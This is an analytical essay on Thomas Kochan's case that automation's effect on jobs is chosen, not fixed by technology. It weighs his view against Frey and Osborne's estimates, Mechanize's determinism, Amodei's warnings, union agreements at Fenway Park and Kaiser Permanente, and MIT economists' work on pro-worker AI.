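# Thomas Kochan's case against technological determinism about automation and jobs

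## The forecasts of lost jobs and the claim that technology decides

Thomas Kochan is an emeritus professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management whose field is industrial relations, the study of how employers, workers, unions and governments settle the terms of work. He disputes the idea that robots and artificial intelligence (AI) will destroy a fixed number of jobs whatever anyone does. In *Robots won't steal our jobs if we put workers at center*, Kochan and Dyer (2017) write that there is "no absolute law" that this must happen, and that society need not be passive about how people design and introduce the machines.

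Kochan opposes a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along its own path and has the same social effects regardless of what people choose. In arguments about work, this view tends to combine three claims that need different evidence. The technical claim is that a machine could do a particular job. The forecast is that employers will use the machine and the job will disappear. The claim about power is that no government, union or manager could change that outcome. Showing that a computer can drive a lorry does not show that haulage firms will buy it. If they do buy it, lawmakers may still have influenced when they did so and what happened to the drivers.

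Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the prominent debates about AI's future are better understood as philosophical disagreements about technological change than as disputes over material facts. This description fits the claim about power better than the technical claim, which people have at least tried to measure.

### Where the 47% came from

The best-known estimate of how many American jobs computers and robots could take over comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the Oxford machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne. The journal version appeared in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 2017. Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists the tasks in each occupation and rates the abilities it requires.

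Frey and Osborne began by working through task descriptions with a group of machine-learning researchers and labelling by hand the 70 occupations they felt surest about. They gave an occupation a 1 if they judged that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

They then identified three "bottlenecks" that make a job hard to automate and that they expected to last a decade or two: perceiving and handling objects in untidy surroundings, creativity, and social intelligence. They used nine O\*NET ratings as proxies: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped positions for the physical tasks; originality and fine arts for creativity; and social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others for social intelligence. The scales include example tasks. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is near the bottom and open-heart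 surgery is near the top.

Frey and Osborne next trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It learned to use the nine ratings to compute a hidden score, *f*, for how automatable an occupation is. The formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) converts that score into a probability, so a score of zero gives 50% and higher scores give probabilities closer to 100%. The classifier used a Gaussian process, a method that can fit curved relations between the ratings and the score. To check it, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this over 100 random splits. It averaged 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork, compared with 0.827 for a straight-line model.

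That is a good result, but it shows only that the classifier could reproduce the experts' opinions, not whether those opinions were right. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody can know whether an occupation can be automated until machines have taken it over.

Finally, they ran the classifier on all 702 occupations for which they had data, which together employed about 138 million Americans in 2010. They classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as "high risk" and those below 0.3 as "low risk". The high-risk group held 47% of employment, or roughly 65 million jobs, with 19% in the middle and 33% at low risk. The 47% figure depends a good deal on the cut-off, because an occupation at 0.71 adds all its workers to the total while one at 0.69 adds none.

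The 47% figure is an estimate of automation risk, meaning whether machines could technically do a job, and not of job loss. Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," and listed what they had left out, including wages, the price of machines, regulation and political resistance. They noted, for example, that in 2011 the British government scrapped a £12.7 billion project for electronic patient records after doctors resisted it. Their historical chapter retells the story of William Lee, who invented a knitting machine in 1589 but could not get a patent because Elizabeth I feared for the hand-knitters' livelihoods. Frey and Osborne concluded that the balance between protecting jobs and technical progress largely reflects "the balance of power in society", which is consistent with Kochan's argument.

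Other passages are looser. The high-risk jobs could disappear "perhaps over the next decade or two", and readers may treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline". The text therefore gave readers some reason to take the 47% for a forecast. Frey and Osborne have not been wholly consistent since. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) wrote, "Our study wasn't even a prediction," and protested that people had read an "employment apocalypse" into it. Yet Frey also told the New Statesman that it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

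One of Osborne and Frey's examples again conflates what machines can do with what employers will do. The experts had labelled waiters as safe, but the classifier rated them as at risk, and Osborne and Frey considered it "proven right" when a restaurant chain without waiters opened. A single chain is evidence that a restaurant can operate without waiters, but it hardly indicates how many waiters will lose their jobs.

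They revisited the bottlenecks after the arrival of chatbots. In 2013 they had cited the failure of chat programs to pass as human in an annual contest as a sign of how hard social intelligence was for machines. Ten years later they were assessing models of GPT-4's generation. Frey (2023) reported in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* that they now thought AI might replace people in many virtual settings, because machines can potentially do tasks that people can do remotely. "In the absence of major breakthroughs", they still expected in-person relationships to resist automation and people to stay involved where errors are costly.

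### One occupation, counted two ways

The economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that the 47% was far too high even as a measure of technical risk. They objected that machines take over tasks, the separate activities that make up a job, and that people with the same job title do different tasks.

Arntz and colleagues' clearest example is bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks. Frey and Osborne gave the occupation a 98% probability of automation, so all these clerks count towards the 47% of jobs at high risk. But in a survey of American workers, only 24% of these clerks did their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The other 76% spent some of their time on work that Arntz and colleagues considered hard to automate.

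Those survey shares illustrate the reasoning but were not used in the calculation. The economists instead attached Frey and Osborne's probabilities to individual Americans in an OECD survey of adult skills. The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each person matched several probabilities, which the economists repeatedly reweighted to favour those that best fitted the person's job. They then estimated how the probability varied with people's tasks at work, education, pay, sector and other characteristics, and used the results to predict a probability for each worker. Most workers' probabilities moved towards the middle of the range. Only 9% of Americans still had a probability of 70% or more. The average share across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

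Osborne and Frey fairly objected that the model used sex, education and income as inputs, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate had a lower estimated risk from self-driving cars than a man who had driven for decades. They also doubted that tasks differ so much within an occupation, and pointed out that firms can simplify work to suit a machine, as farms did for the tractor. Predictions from this kind of model also usually bunch towards the middle, which lowers the headline figure because it counts only people with an estimated risk above 70%. Some of the fall from 47% to 9% therefore probably comes from the statistical method rather than from accounting for tasks such as clerks' meetings.

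Both numbers rest on the same set of expert labels from 2013, and on survey and employment data that are older still, so they don't measure what AI can do in 2026. The economists' explanation of why "jobs at risk" should never be read as jobs lost still holds. Firms adopt technology slowly, for economic, legal and social reasons. Workers switch to other tasks when a machine takes over some of theirs. New technology also creates demand for labour elsewhere. Osborne and Frey's own favourite comparison supports this explanation. More than 40% of the American workforce was in agriculture in 1900 and less than 2% is now, but this vast loss of farm jobs did not leave two-fifths of the workforce unemployed.

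### The case that nobody can change the outcome

An estimate of how many jobs could be automated, whether high or low, cannot show that the outcome is beyond anyone's control. That claim needs a separate argument, and Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the entire economy, make one in *The future of AI is already written*. They deny that society can choose between AI that automates whole jobs and AI that only augments workers, making them better at a task or able to do new ones. They write that people like to think of humanity as a ship's captain, but that it is "more like a roaring stream flowing into a valley", and that barriers "will only delay the inevitable".

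The determinist argument starts from the history of invention. In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Even societies with no contact converge. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, he found irrigation, street grids, currency and a tax-collecting bureaucracy. If inventions arrive whenever their prerequisites are in place, one inventor's refusal changes very little, because someone else will soon invent the same thing.

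On this view, competition forces countries and companies to adopt AI. Barnett and colleagues grant that the United States nearly ended nuclear power, but it could burn coal and gas instead. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many states built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery failed in the early nineteenth century, as did American limits on strong encryption in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues liken AI to nuclear weapons because it could raise productivity almost everywhere, so that "any nation that chooses not to adopt AI will quickly fall far behind". Companies face the same pressure. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that every one of the scores of chief executives its reporters had talked to was working out how AI could replace staff at scale. A firm that holds back while its rivals cut their costs may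 go out of business.

The argument about whole jobs matters most for workers. A better vacuum still needs a cleaner in each room, but a thousand robots that work alone can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. Barnett and colleagues think that the same holds for virtually every job, and that AI augments workers only while its abilities are limited. If they are right, the task-based studies are no longer reassuring, because a bookkeeper cannot switch to other tasks when the machine does those as well.

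This is a strong argument that the technology will exist, but a much weaker one about what happens to people. The fact that two men hit on the same way to smelt aluminium does not determine how many workers a smelter employs, what it pays them, or who supports the town if it closes. Barnett and colleagues also allow that delay and regulation may be possible, and a thirty-year delay, though negligible on the scale of civilisations, is most of a working life. They concede that human cloning looks like a real case of restraint, but reply that only one generation has passed. By that standard, any successful restraint can count as a delay that has not ended yet, which makes the thesis very hard to test. They also treat a likelihood as a certainty when they move from saying that fully autonomous AI "will likely be far more competitive" to calling its creation inevitable.

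The founders have a commercial stake in the conclusion (the essay closes with a job advertisement), though that does not make it false. In his reply, *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects "total technological determinism" and argues that people can push some technologies ahead of others.

### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He repeated the 50% figure in January 2026 but now used the word "disrupt", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). By July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, was reporting no significant effect from AI on the US labour market so far, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar*.

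Amodei does sound like a determinist about the arrival of powerful AI, but he treats the harm it might do as undecided. "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it," he told Axios, but he added that people could steer it ten degrees if they acted now. He also suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models to redistribute. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes humanity's passage into the age of powerful AI as "turbulent and inevitable", and on the same page calls the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling.

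In June 2026 Amodei moved somewhat closer to the determinists. He wrote that lasting job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology" because AI so broadly replicates human cognition (quoted in Business Today, 2026). Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) is more guarded, saying that some displacement may be intrinsic, that nobody can say how much, and that the company is working "to prevent or minimize it". Amodei still asked governments to act. He said he gave his warnings so that policymakers and firms could "adapt and respond", Fortune (2026) reported, and he wanted better data on displacement and incentives to slow it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) adds that the incentives would reward employers for retaining staff, and that a tax on AI companies could fund a universal basic income if demand for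 labour fell permanently.

Amodei forecasts lost jobs but also proposes policies to reduce the losses or make them less painful, whereas Mechanize claims that the outcome is inevitable. Kochan's disagreement with Amodei is therefore narrower than his disagreement with Mechanize. Most of Amodei's remedies slow the displacement or compensate people for it, but Kochan wants workers to have a say earlier, while managers and engineers are still deciding what the technology is for.

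## Kochan's argument that the outcome is chosen

Kochan has argued since at least 2017 that people choose what automation does to jobs, and he has grown more worried about the choices they are making. In *It is not technology that will steal your job*, published in The Irish Times, he rejects the view that technology follows its own path "as if there is some iron law of physics". He also thinks debates about work focus too much on technology, because globalisation, migration, climate change and workers' reactions to inequality will matter too.

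The fullest version of the argument comes from Kochan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*. In outline, it runs like this:

1. Machines have no goals of their own, so somebody has to decide what an AI system is for.
2. Developers and employers now make that decision, and if left to themselves they will mostly aim to save labour.
3. The effect on jobs depends on that goal, on how managers introduce the technology and on how they reorganise work around it.
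4. Law, collective bargaining and management practice can change who makes these decisions.
5. Technology alone therefore does not settle how many jobs AI destroys, or how good the remaining jobs are.

Kochan starts with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote of machines that "we give them objectives to achieve". Kochan asks who this "we" is.

Determinists can accept that people choose the goals. They mostly dispute that law and bargaining can change the result, because competition may leave only one profitable choice. Even if people can choose the outcome, Kochan's own description of American law shows that the workers it affects most have little say in it. They have a weak right to negotiate over the effects of new technology and no right to take part in designing it, and in 2021 he thought a bill to change this was unlikely to get serious attention. Kochan, Armstrong and colleagues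 (2023), in *Bringing Worker Voice Into Generative AI*, add that unions represent about 10% of American workers, and only 6% in the private sector.

### Strategic choice

Kochan was making this kind of argument long before he became interested in AI. In the early 1980s, the usual theory of industrial relations explained change as employers and unions adapting to shifts in markets, technology and the law. In *Strategic choice and industrial relations theory and practice*, Kochan, McKersie and Cappelli (1983) countered that these outside pressures are often too weak, at least in the short run, to determine what either side does. A company has some freedom over where it builds a plant, and a union over which workplaces it tries to organise.

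Kochan, Harry Katz and Robert McKersie developed the theory in their 1986 book *The Transformation of American Industrial Relations*. They distinguished three levels of decision: business strategy, collective bargaining, and daily life in the workplace. American unions mostly worked at the middle level, bargaining over pay and conditions. Management alone decided which plants to invest in and which machines to buy, so a union could win good pay in every negotiation and still lose the plant. When Kochan now says that workers should help to define what AI is for, he is asking for them to have a say in business strategy.

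The theory never implied that the choices would favour workers. Kochan, Katz and McKersie used it to explain how employers had built up a non-union sector. The qualification "at least in the short run" is also consistent with the reply from Mechanize's founders that competition wins in the end.

### How the choices shape the result

Kochan uses self-driving vehicles as an example of a goal that somebody chose. Many firms are trying to build vehicles with no driver. He asks why they don't aim instead for safer, more efficient and more accessible transport, which might lead engineers to build better support for drivers. If the goal stays narrow, the burden of adjusting will fall on people who drive for a living, road planners and pedestrians.

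Kochan accepts that cutting labour costs is a legitimate aim but objects to making it the only or the dominant one. He argues that inventors who know little about what workers contribute will then automate too much, and that the public, which paid for much of the underlying research, will have little influence on its use. He also argues that the firm will keep the savings while displaced workers and the rest of society bear much of the cost. The argument from competition is stronger against some of these objections than others. Competition should eventually push a firm to correct its course if too much automation hurts the firm itself, but the market gives it no reason to stop if the costs fall on other people, so the case for outside intervention is stronger there.

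For the 2023 paper, Kochan and his co-authors interviewed more than 50 people, including 22 AI experts. One investor said that the vast majority of the AI development they saw was "labor-replacing as opposed to labor-augmenting". Someone at a large developer said that there was "just no time" to design tools with workers. Another expert described a colleague who did not understand why hospitals would not adopt her breast-cancer tool, since it could replace all the radiologists. These interviews suggest that many developers lean towards replacing people. They provide much weaker support for the paper's conclusion that involving more groups makes augmentation more likely, because Kochan and his co-authors did not compare tools that workers had helped to define with tools defined without them.

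Kochan describes two strategies for designing technology once its goal is set. In the sequential strategy, a vendor builds a general-purpose tool, sells it to executives, and then negotiates with the managers of the affected operations over how to fit it to the firm's work. The personnel department asks only late in the process whether the workers have the right skills and how many of them the firm still needs. In the integrated strategy, managers, engineers and front-line workers design the technology and the jobs together. The 2023 paper mentions a company that tried out generative AI on one customer-service task that team members took turns doing and generally disliked. Under an integrated strategy, the team would help decide which task to hand over to the AI and what to do with the time saved. Kochan traces the integrated strategy to studies of British coal mining in the 1940s and 1950s,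 and he cites research on car plants and hospitals to argue that it is more productive as well as fairer.

Training has to start before the technology arrives, because workers who first see a tool on the day it is installed cannot say much about its design. For the same reason, Kochan wants unions to develop their own technical experts.

The last element is help for people who lose their jobs anyway. Kochan and Dyer point to Ford, which agreed with the United Auto Workers union on early retirement, cash severance and retraining when the company shrank between 2007 and 2010. Kochan goes further in his Irish Times article, suggesting tax reform and perhaps some form of guaranteed income, which is close to what Amodei proposes. However, Jacoby's *Book Review* of *Shaping the Future of Work*, Kochan's book for students, observes that Kochan puts more weight on collaboration among private actors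 than on government.

### What he predicts and what he declines to predict

In 2021 Kochan made four predictions about what would happen if nobody changed the way organisations define, design and introduce AI:

- Developers would use AI to replace workers and human judgement more often than to augment them.
- Firms would automate too many tasks and gain less productivity and innovation than they could have.
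- Inequality would grow, and society would bear much of the cost.
- Workers and others would put up significant opposition to the use of their personal data.

A pessimist who believed in technological determinism could agree with most of this, apart from the point about lost productivity. But Kochan wrote that the predictions could prove wrong if developers involved the people affected, organisations adopted the integrated strategy, workers gained influence and governments expanded help for the displaced. A determinist thinks that these conditions will not change, or that changing them would make little difference.

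Predictions of this kind are hard to test on a whole economy. If AI destroys many jobs, Kochan can reply that nobody changed the conditions. Comparisons between workplaces or countries are more useful, because workers have much more influence in some than in others.

Kochan accepts that AI will eliminate some jobs. He and Dyer wrote in 2017 that there was "no question" about this, and in his 2021 article he expects AI to displace "some unpredictable numbers of workers". He declines to estimate the net effect, an attempt he and Dyer called "not worth the effort" because experts were evenly split. Yet in their next sentence they relied on a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that perhaps fewer than 5% of occupations would disappear entirely within a decade. That forecast doesn't rule out large job losses, because an occupation can lose most of its workers without disappearing.

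Kochan does not name Frey and Osborne in any of these articles. The final report of the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future (2020) mentions only "a widely cited study" that projected nearly half of all jobs would be automated. According to Kochan, MIT created the task force, which also supported his 2021 article, to move discussion away from counting lost jobs. He asks a different question and does not dispute Frey and Osborne's 47% figure, which is reasonable enough, since his argument would hold even if the figure were right.

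### The bank tellers

Kochan and Dyer's example of a job that survived automation has become less convincing. They wrote in 2017 that many people had expected cash machines to replace bank tellers, but that "there are actually more tellers today". This was true compared with the 1970s. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number of American tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. But the number had already fallen to 502,700 by 2016, according to official figures reproduced by CareerPlanner. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 tellers in 2025, about a third fewer than in 2016, and expects 294,500 in 2035, roughly the same number as in 1970.

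Cash machines took over one of a teller's tasks, but banks kept opening branches, and the new branches needed tellers. The Richmond Fed reports that the number of branches peaked at more than 90,000 in 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. Fortune (2026) attributes the decline to mobile banking, which largely replaced the trip to the bank. In 2025, 9% of customers called branches their main way of banking, down from 36% in 2007.

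The tellers' history now fits Mechanize's account fairly well. In that account, employment may survive a machine that does part of a job but not a later one that does nearly all of it. Kochan writes about the choices of developers, managers, workers and governments, but his argument leaves out customers, millions of whom chose to bank by phone. Consulting tellers about the design of branch technology could hardly have kept those customers coming in. The case for his other remedies looks stronger. Banks hired more loan officers and fraud specialists as retail banking expanded, yet only 4% of tellers move into higher-paid roles such as loan officer, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*.

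### Fenway Park

Kochan has also tried to put his ideas into practice. At Fenway Park, Boston's baseball stadium, the catering company Aramark had brought in self-checkout machines. UNITE HERE Local 26 announced in *Fenway Workers to Hold Strike Vote from June 13 15* (2025) that the workers were fighting for "an End to Automation". The workers struck for three games in July 2025, and Kochan was a mediator in the negotiations. That December the union's members ratified a five-year contract by 246 votes to 35.

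Front Office Sports' *Fenway Workers Finally Reach Contract After Yearlong Dispute* reports that Aramark keeps the machines but must provide one worker for every two of them, and that union members will check customers' ages. The contract also guarantees income and staffing as Aramark automates further, and raises untipped workers' pay by $10 an hour over five years. The workers also gained advance notice of automated beer sellers and a right to be consulted on them, Kochan writes in *Heeding the pope’s call to ensure AI protects human dignity*, a 2026 essay that followed Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI.

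Carlos Aramayo, the union's president, told GBH (2025) that the machines would stay but "our members aren't gonna bear the cost of that". This is a real gain for the workers, but it took a strike. It also came after Aramark had chosen the machines, so the process was closer to Kochan's sequential strategy than to his integrated one. If each machine replaces one staffed till, a rule of one worker to two machines still halves the number of workers needed. How well the workers are protected therefore depends largely on the income and staffing guarantees, which have been in force for a single baseball season.

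### Kaiser Permanente

The agreement between Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions comes closer to the integrated strategy. The Alliance represents about 62,000 Kaiser employees. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how Kochan presented his framework to both sides before bargaining began. His team then agreed to observe the talks on AI without advising the negotiators, although he repeated the presentation at both sides' request.

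The two sides settled on a task force with five members from labour and five from management. It will discuss AI projects that affect more than one of Kaiser's regional markets, recommend training and evaluate how the agreement works. Under the agreement, Kaiser's existing unit-based teams, more than 3,500 groups of front-line staff and managers, will also be asked to suggest problems that AI might solve. Kaiser must tell the union about any new AI that monitors productivity or performance.

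The hardest argument was over when workers should first be involved. Union representatives wanted a part in defining the problem. Some managers thought the start of implementation planning was the earliest realistic point, citing confidentiality and the number of separate places in Kaiser where people buy technology. The final text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), promises employee input into a technology "lifecycle, which may include" problem identification. Because of the word "may", workers have no firm guarantee of input at the stage Kochan cares about most. Kochan and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement's statement of values sets no clear, enforceable guardrails. Protection against layoffs comes from an agreement the partnership reached in its early years.

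Kaiser and the unions still disagreed over pay. The unions held a five-day strike in October 2025, and nurses and other clinicians in California and Hawaii walked out for about a month early in 2026. Kaiser ended national bargaining and dealt with the local unions separately. The local unions eventually accepted the 21.5% raise over four years that Kaiser had offered in October, and both sides attached the AI agreement to each local contract. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) reports that members ratified 52 contracts in all.

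Kochan and his co-authors take the survival of the AI terms as a sign of shared commitment, but the terms may also have survived because they require little of Kaiser. In July 2026 they still listed the launch of the task force as a next step, so there were no employment results to report. So far, the agreement shows that a large employer will agree to consult workers about AI, but not that consultation saves jobs.

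### The Treaty of Detroit

Kochan also wants workers to share in what AI produces. His model is the "Treaty of Detroit", the 1950 contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers, which tied pay rises to the cost of living and to the growth of productivity, or output per hour of work, in the national economy. In his 2026 essay, Kochan credits the contract with building the American middle class over the next 30 years.

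Suppose a worker earns $20 an hour, prices rise by 3% and national productivity rises by 2%. The cost-of-living part raises the wage to $20.60, which buys what $20 bought before. The productivity part raises it to about $21.01, a real gain of 41 cents. After ten such years, the wage would buy about 22% more. If AI raised productivity growth to 5% a year, it would buy about 63% more after ten years, and workers would not have to fight for each raise.

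However, the formula covers pay but not the number of jobs, so General Motors could have honoured it with half as many workers. If a firm's productivity grows more slowly than the nation's, the formula also makes labour more expensive relative to the firm's output, which gives it a reason to automate. And a powerful union backed the original deal, at a time when, by Kochan's figures, about a third of the workforce was unionised.

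### The pursuit of AGI

Kochan's tone has sharpened since 2017, when he and Dyer mainly urged readers not to be passive. In the 2026 essay he turns to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically valuable work. He calls developers' quest for it "a ticket to using AI to displace as many workers" as possible and "to destroy jobs for generations". A strong worker voice, he writes, could redirect developers towards augmenting people's skills.

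Kochan seems to grant that AGI, once built, would eliminate jobs on a huge scale, and he places the choice earlier, in the decision to pursue it. This brings him closer to the determinists than he may intend. If developers succeed anyway, redesigning jobs and training workers would achieve much less, because people would do few tasks better than AGI.

It also means that workers need influence over AI developers as well as over their own employers. Kochan and colleagues hope that big customers such as Kaiser will lead developers to build tools that meet workers' needs. A union leader from the entertainment industry, interviewed by Kochan's team for the 2023 paper, was less hopeful. The union had just won limits on AI from Hollywood's eight biggest employers, but the leader said "we have no deal with OpenAI, with Microsoft, with Facebook". In December 2023 the AFL-CIO, the main American union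 federation, reached an agreement with Microsoft. The company promised to share information about AI, the unions would pass on workers' experience to its developers, and both would explore policy together. The terms do not let the unions stop Microsoft from building a system that replaces their members.

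## What Kochan shares with Acemoglu and other MIT colleagues, and where they differ

The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson share Kochan's view that people can choose what AI does to work. They mostly ask which technologies companies develop and why, whereas Kochan asks who has a say when an employer brings them in. Some of the economists' research also complicates his case, because it suggests that when workers win higher pay, this can encourage firms to automate.

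### Colleagues rather than co-authors

In spring 2018 MIT's president, Rafael Reif, set up the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future. Autor and David Mindell, a historian of engineering, chaired it. More than 20 academics from 12 departments took part. Kochan was a member, according to MIT News.

In its 2019 report, the task force rejected determinism in terms close to Kochan's. It wrote that whether new technology would improve living standards and working conditions was "not predetermined" but would depend on institutions, investment and policy. In a passage headed "the case against fatalism", the members pointed out that Germany, Canada, Japan, Korea and Britain had access to much the same technology as the United States, yet shared the gains from rising productivity far more equally. This is good evidence against determinism about pay, but weaker evidence against determinism about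 the number of jobs. The task force also forecast that over the next two decades, rich countries would have more vacancies than able-bodied adults to fill them. Kochan generally declines to make such forecasts.

Kochan contributed a research brief, *Worker Voice, Representation, and Implications for Public Policies* (2020). In it, he quoted the task force's view that America's nearly "voiceless" model of employment was out of balance, and thanked Autor for comments on a draft. Kochan has also drawn on *Power and Progress* (2023), in which Acemoglu and Johnson argue that new technology has brought widely shared prosperity only when people challenged the narrow elite that controlled it.

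Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson now work together at MIT's Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work, which grew in 2025 out of an earlier MIT initiative. They are linked to Kochan by shared institutions and views rather than joint papers. Their main paper on AI and work cites no research led by Kochan.

### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Expertise commands high pay only if a job requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn about $40,000 a year and controllers about $145,000. Almost any adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training.

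The economists imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance, an occupation that employed 161,000 Americans in 2024 at a median wage of $79,000.

The Automator uses cameras and sensors on a hard hat to guide an untrained worker through each repair. Its developers hope robots will eventually do the physical work too. Even if robots never do and airlines hire more people, pay will fall, because an airline has no reason to pay a trained mechanic's wage to someone who only follows instructions.

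The Assistant needs a trained mechanic. The mechanic uploads photographs, notes and diagnostic data, and the Assistant suggests tests, fills in the paperwork and offers simulated faults to practise on. This lets mechanics take on harder repairs, but it also helps novices catch up with veterans more quickly, so the veterans face more competition for work that used to be theirs.

The third tool, Liftoff, trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft. It adds to their expertise without taking work from anyone, because hardly anybody does the job yet.

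All three tools help keep aircraft flying and could raise productivity, so no one could tell from a firm's productivity figures which kind it had bought.

### Why only new tasks are clearly good for workers

Acemoglu and colleagues generalise from examples like these to five kinds of technological change. Most real tools combine several of them.

| Kind of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise | Pro-worker? |
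|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: speeds up work people already do | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting: improves a machine already in use | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall | Unclear |
| Automation: a machine takes over a task | A robot that installs cables | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling: lets less expert people do an expert's task | A pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts | Unclear |
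| New-task-creating: gives people work that did not exist | Fibre-optic networks, which need specialist installers | Rises | Yes |

A faster tool can raise or lower a worker's earnings, depending on how far prices fall. Suppose an electrician wires 10 rooms a day at $40 each and earns $400. A better tool raises the number to 15, but every rival buys one too and the price drops to $25 a room. The electrician now earns $375 a day for wiring 50% more rooms. If the price had settled at $30, the electrician would have earned $450.

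This makes the economists' test stricter than Kochan's. He usually contrasts replacing workers with augmenting them. Both the cable stripper and the mechanic's Assistant would count as augmentation, even though either could lower some workers' pay.

New tasks have mattered a great deal historically. The economists cite research by Autor and others showing that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in specialties that did not exist in 1940. The same research found that before 1980, new work appeared in factories and offices, roughly where automation was removing it. After 1980, much of it appeared in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require a degree that displaced factory workers and clerks did not have.

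New tasks may be good for workers as a group but do little for the people who lost their jobs to machines. The paper's "unambiguously pro-worker" verdict also depends partly on how it defines a new task. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehousing and delivery, but the economists call these closer to "more work" than to "new work" because almost anyone could learn them quickly. Liftoff harms nobody because the economists assume there are almost no spacecraft technicians for it to harm, and they admit such cases are rare.

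### Why the market may favour automation

Acemoglu and colleagues think firms are underinvesting in pro-worker tools, even though profit-seeking firms ought to want such tools if they make staff more productive. They blame both the buyers and the makers of AI.

Managers who buy technology may choose a machine because it weakens workers' bargaining power. In a firm with bad union relations, automation reduces the company's dependence on union members and strengthens its position in negotiations, while a tool that made those members more valuable would do the opposite. Managers without a union may reason similarly if their staff earn more than they could elsewhere, since making those workers replaceable shifts money from them to shareholders. The firm can gain from this even when total output falls.

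Developers build what customers ask for and what they already know how to sell. The leading AI companies have become good at selling automation software to businesses, and start-ups that hope to sell to those companies, or to be bought by them, tend to build the same kind of product. The economists also blame the ideal of AGI. Researchers whose highest ambition is a machine that outperforms people at everything will put less effort into tools that need a skilled person, and a firm that expects AGI within a few years has little reason to invest in such tools.

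The evidence for this diagnosis is thin. Acemoglu and colleagues say there are no authoritative estimates of how AI investment divides between automation and pro-worker tools, so they rely on anecdotes and their own "informal assessment". Kochan's 2023 interviews with AI experts also support the diagnosis, but they are anecdotal too. The economists concede that pro-worker tools might simply be less profitable, which is what a determinist would expect. Their best evidence is for the narrower claim that firms target well-paid work.

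### Who decides how the tool is used

The economists offer nine directions for policy, including using government spending on health care and education to create demand for pro-worker tools, funding research, enforcing antitrust law and ending a tax bias that makes hiring a person costlier than buying software. Worker voice is also one of the nine and gets a single paragraph. There, the economists describe a role for unions and other civil society groups in explaining what workers need and campaigning for protective rules, such as limits on surveillance. They do not propose in that paragraph that these groups bargain with employers over the design of technology.

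Bargaining is central to Kochan's argument. His 2020 brief defines power as workers' ability to get employers to do something they "would not do on their own". He wanted Congress to make the design and introduction of technology a mandatory subject of collective bargaining, and to allow workplace committees and worker seats on company boards. He drew on a 2017 national survey in which a majority of workers said they had less influence over new technology than they ought to have, and 48% of non-union workers said they would vote for a union. In a follow-up survey, people were less willing to join an organisation if it used strikes, but the Fenway Park workers had to strike to get their guarantees on automation.

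One of the economists' examples shows why Kochan's approach is needed alongside theirs. They describe an AI assistant for cleaners, developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It explains tasks such as removing a stain, then uses a camera to check that the work meets the contract. The economists guess that its technology differs little from that of Flex, the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They regard the assistant as potentially pro-worker and Flex as not, because "the difference between these tools is intention rather than technology". They cannot say whether employers will eventually use the assistant as Amazon uses Flex.

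If the same software can support a worker or police one, then subsidies and taxes that steer developers will not determine how a firm uses it. Somebody inside the firm decides that, and Kochan's integrated strategy, in which workers help to design the technology and the jobs together, is meant to change who decides. But this strategy does not steer developers, so the staff of a hospital or warehouse who help to choose among the tools on sale will have poor options if developers build only tools for replacing people.

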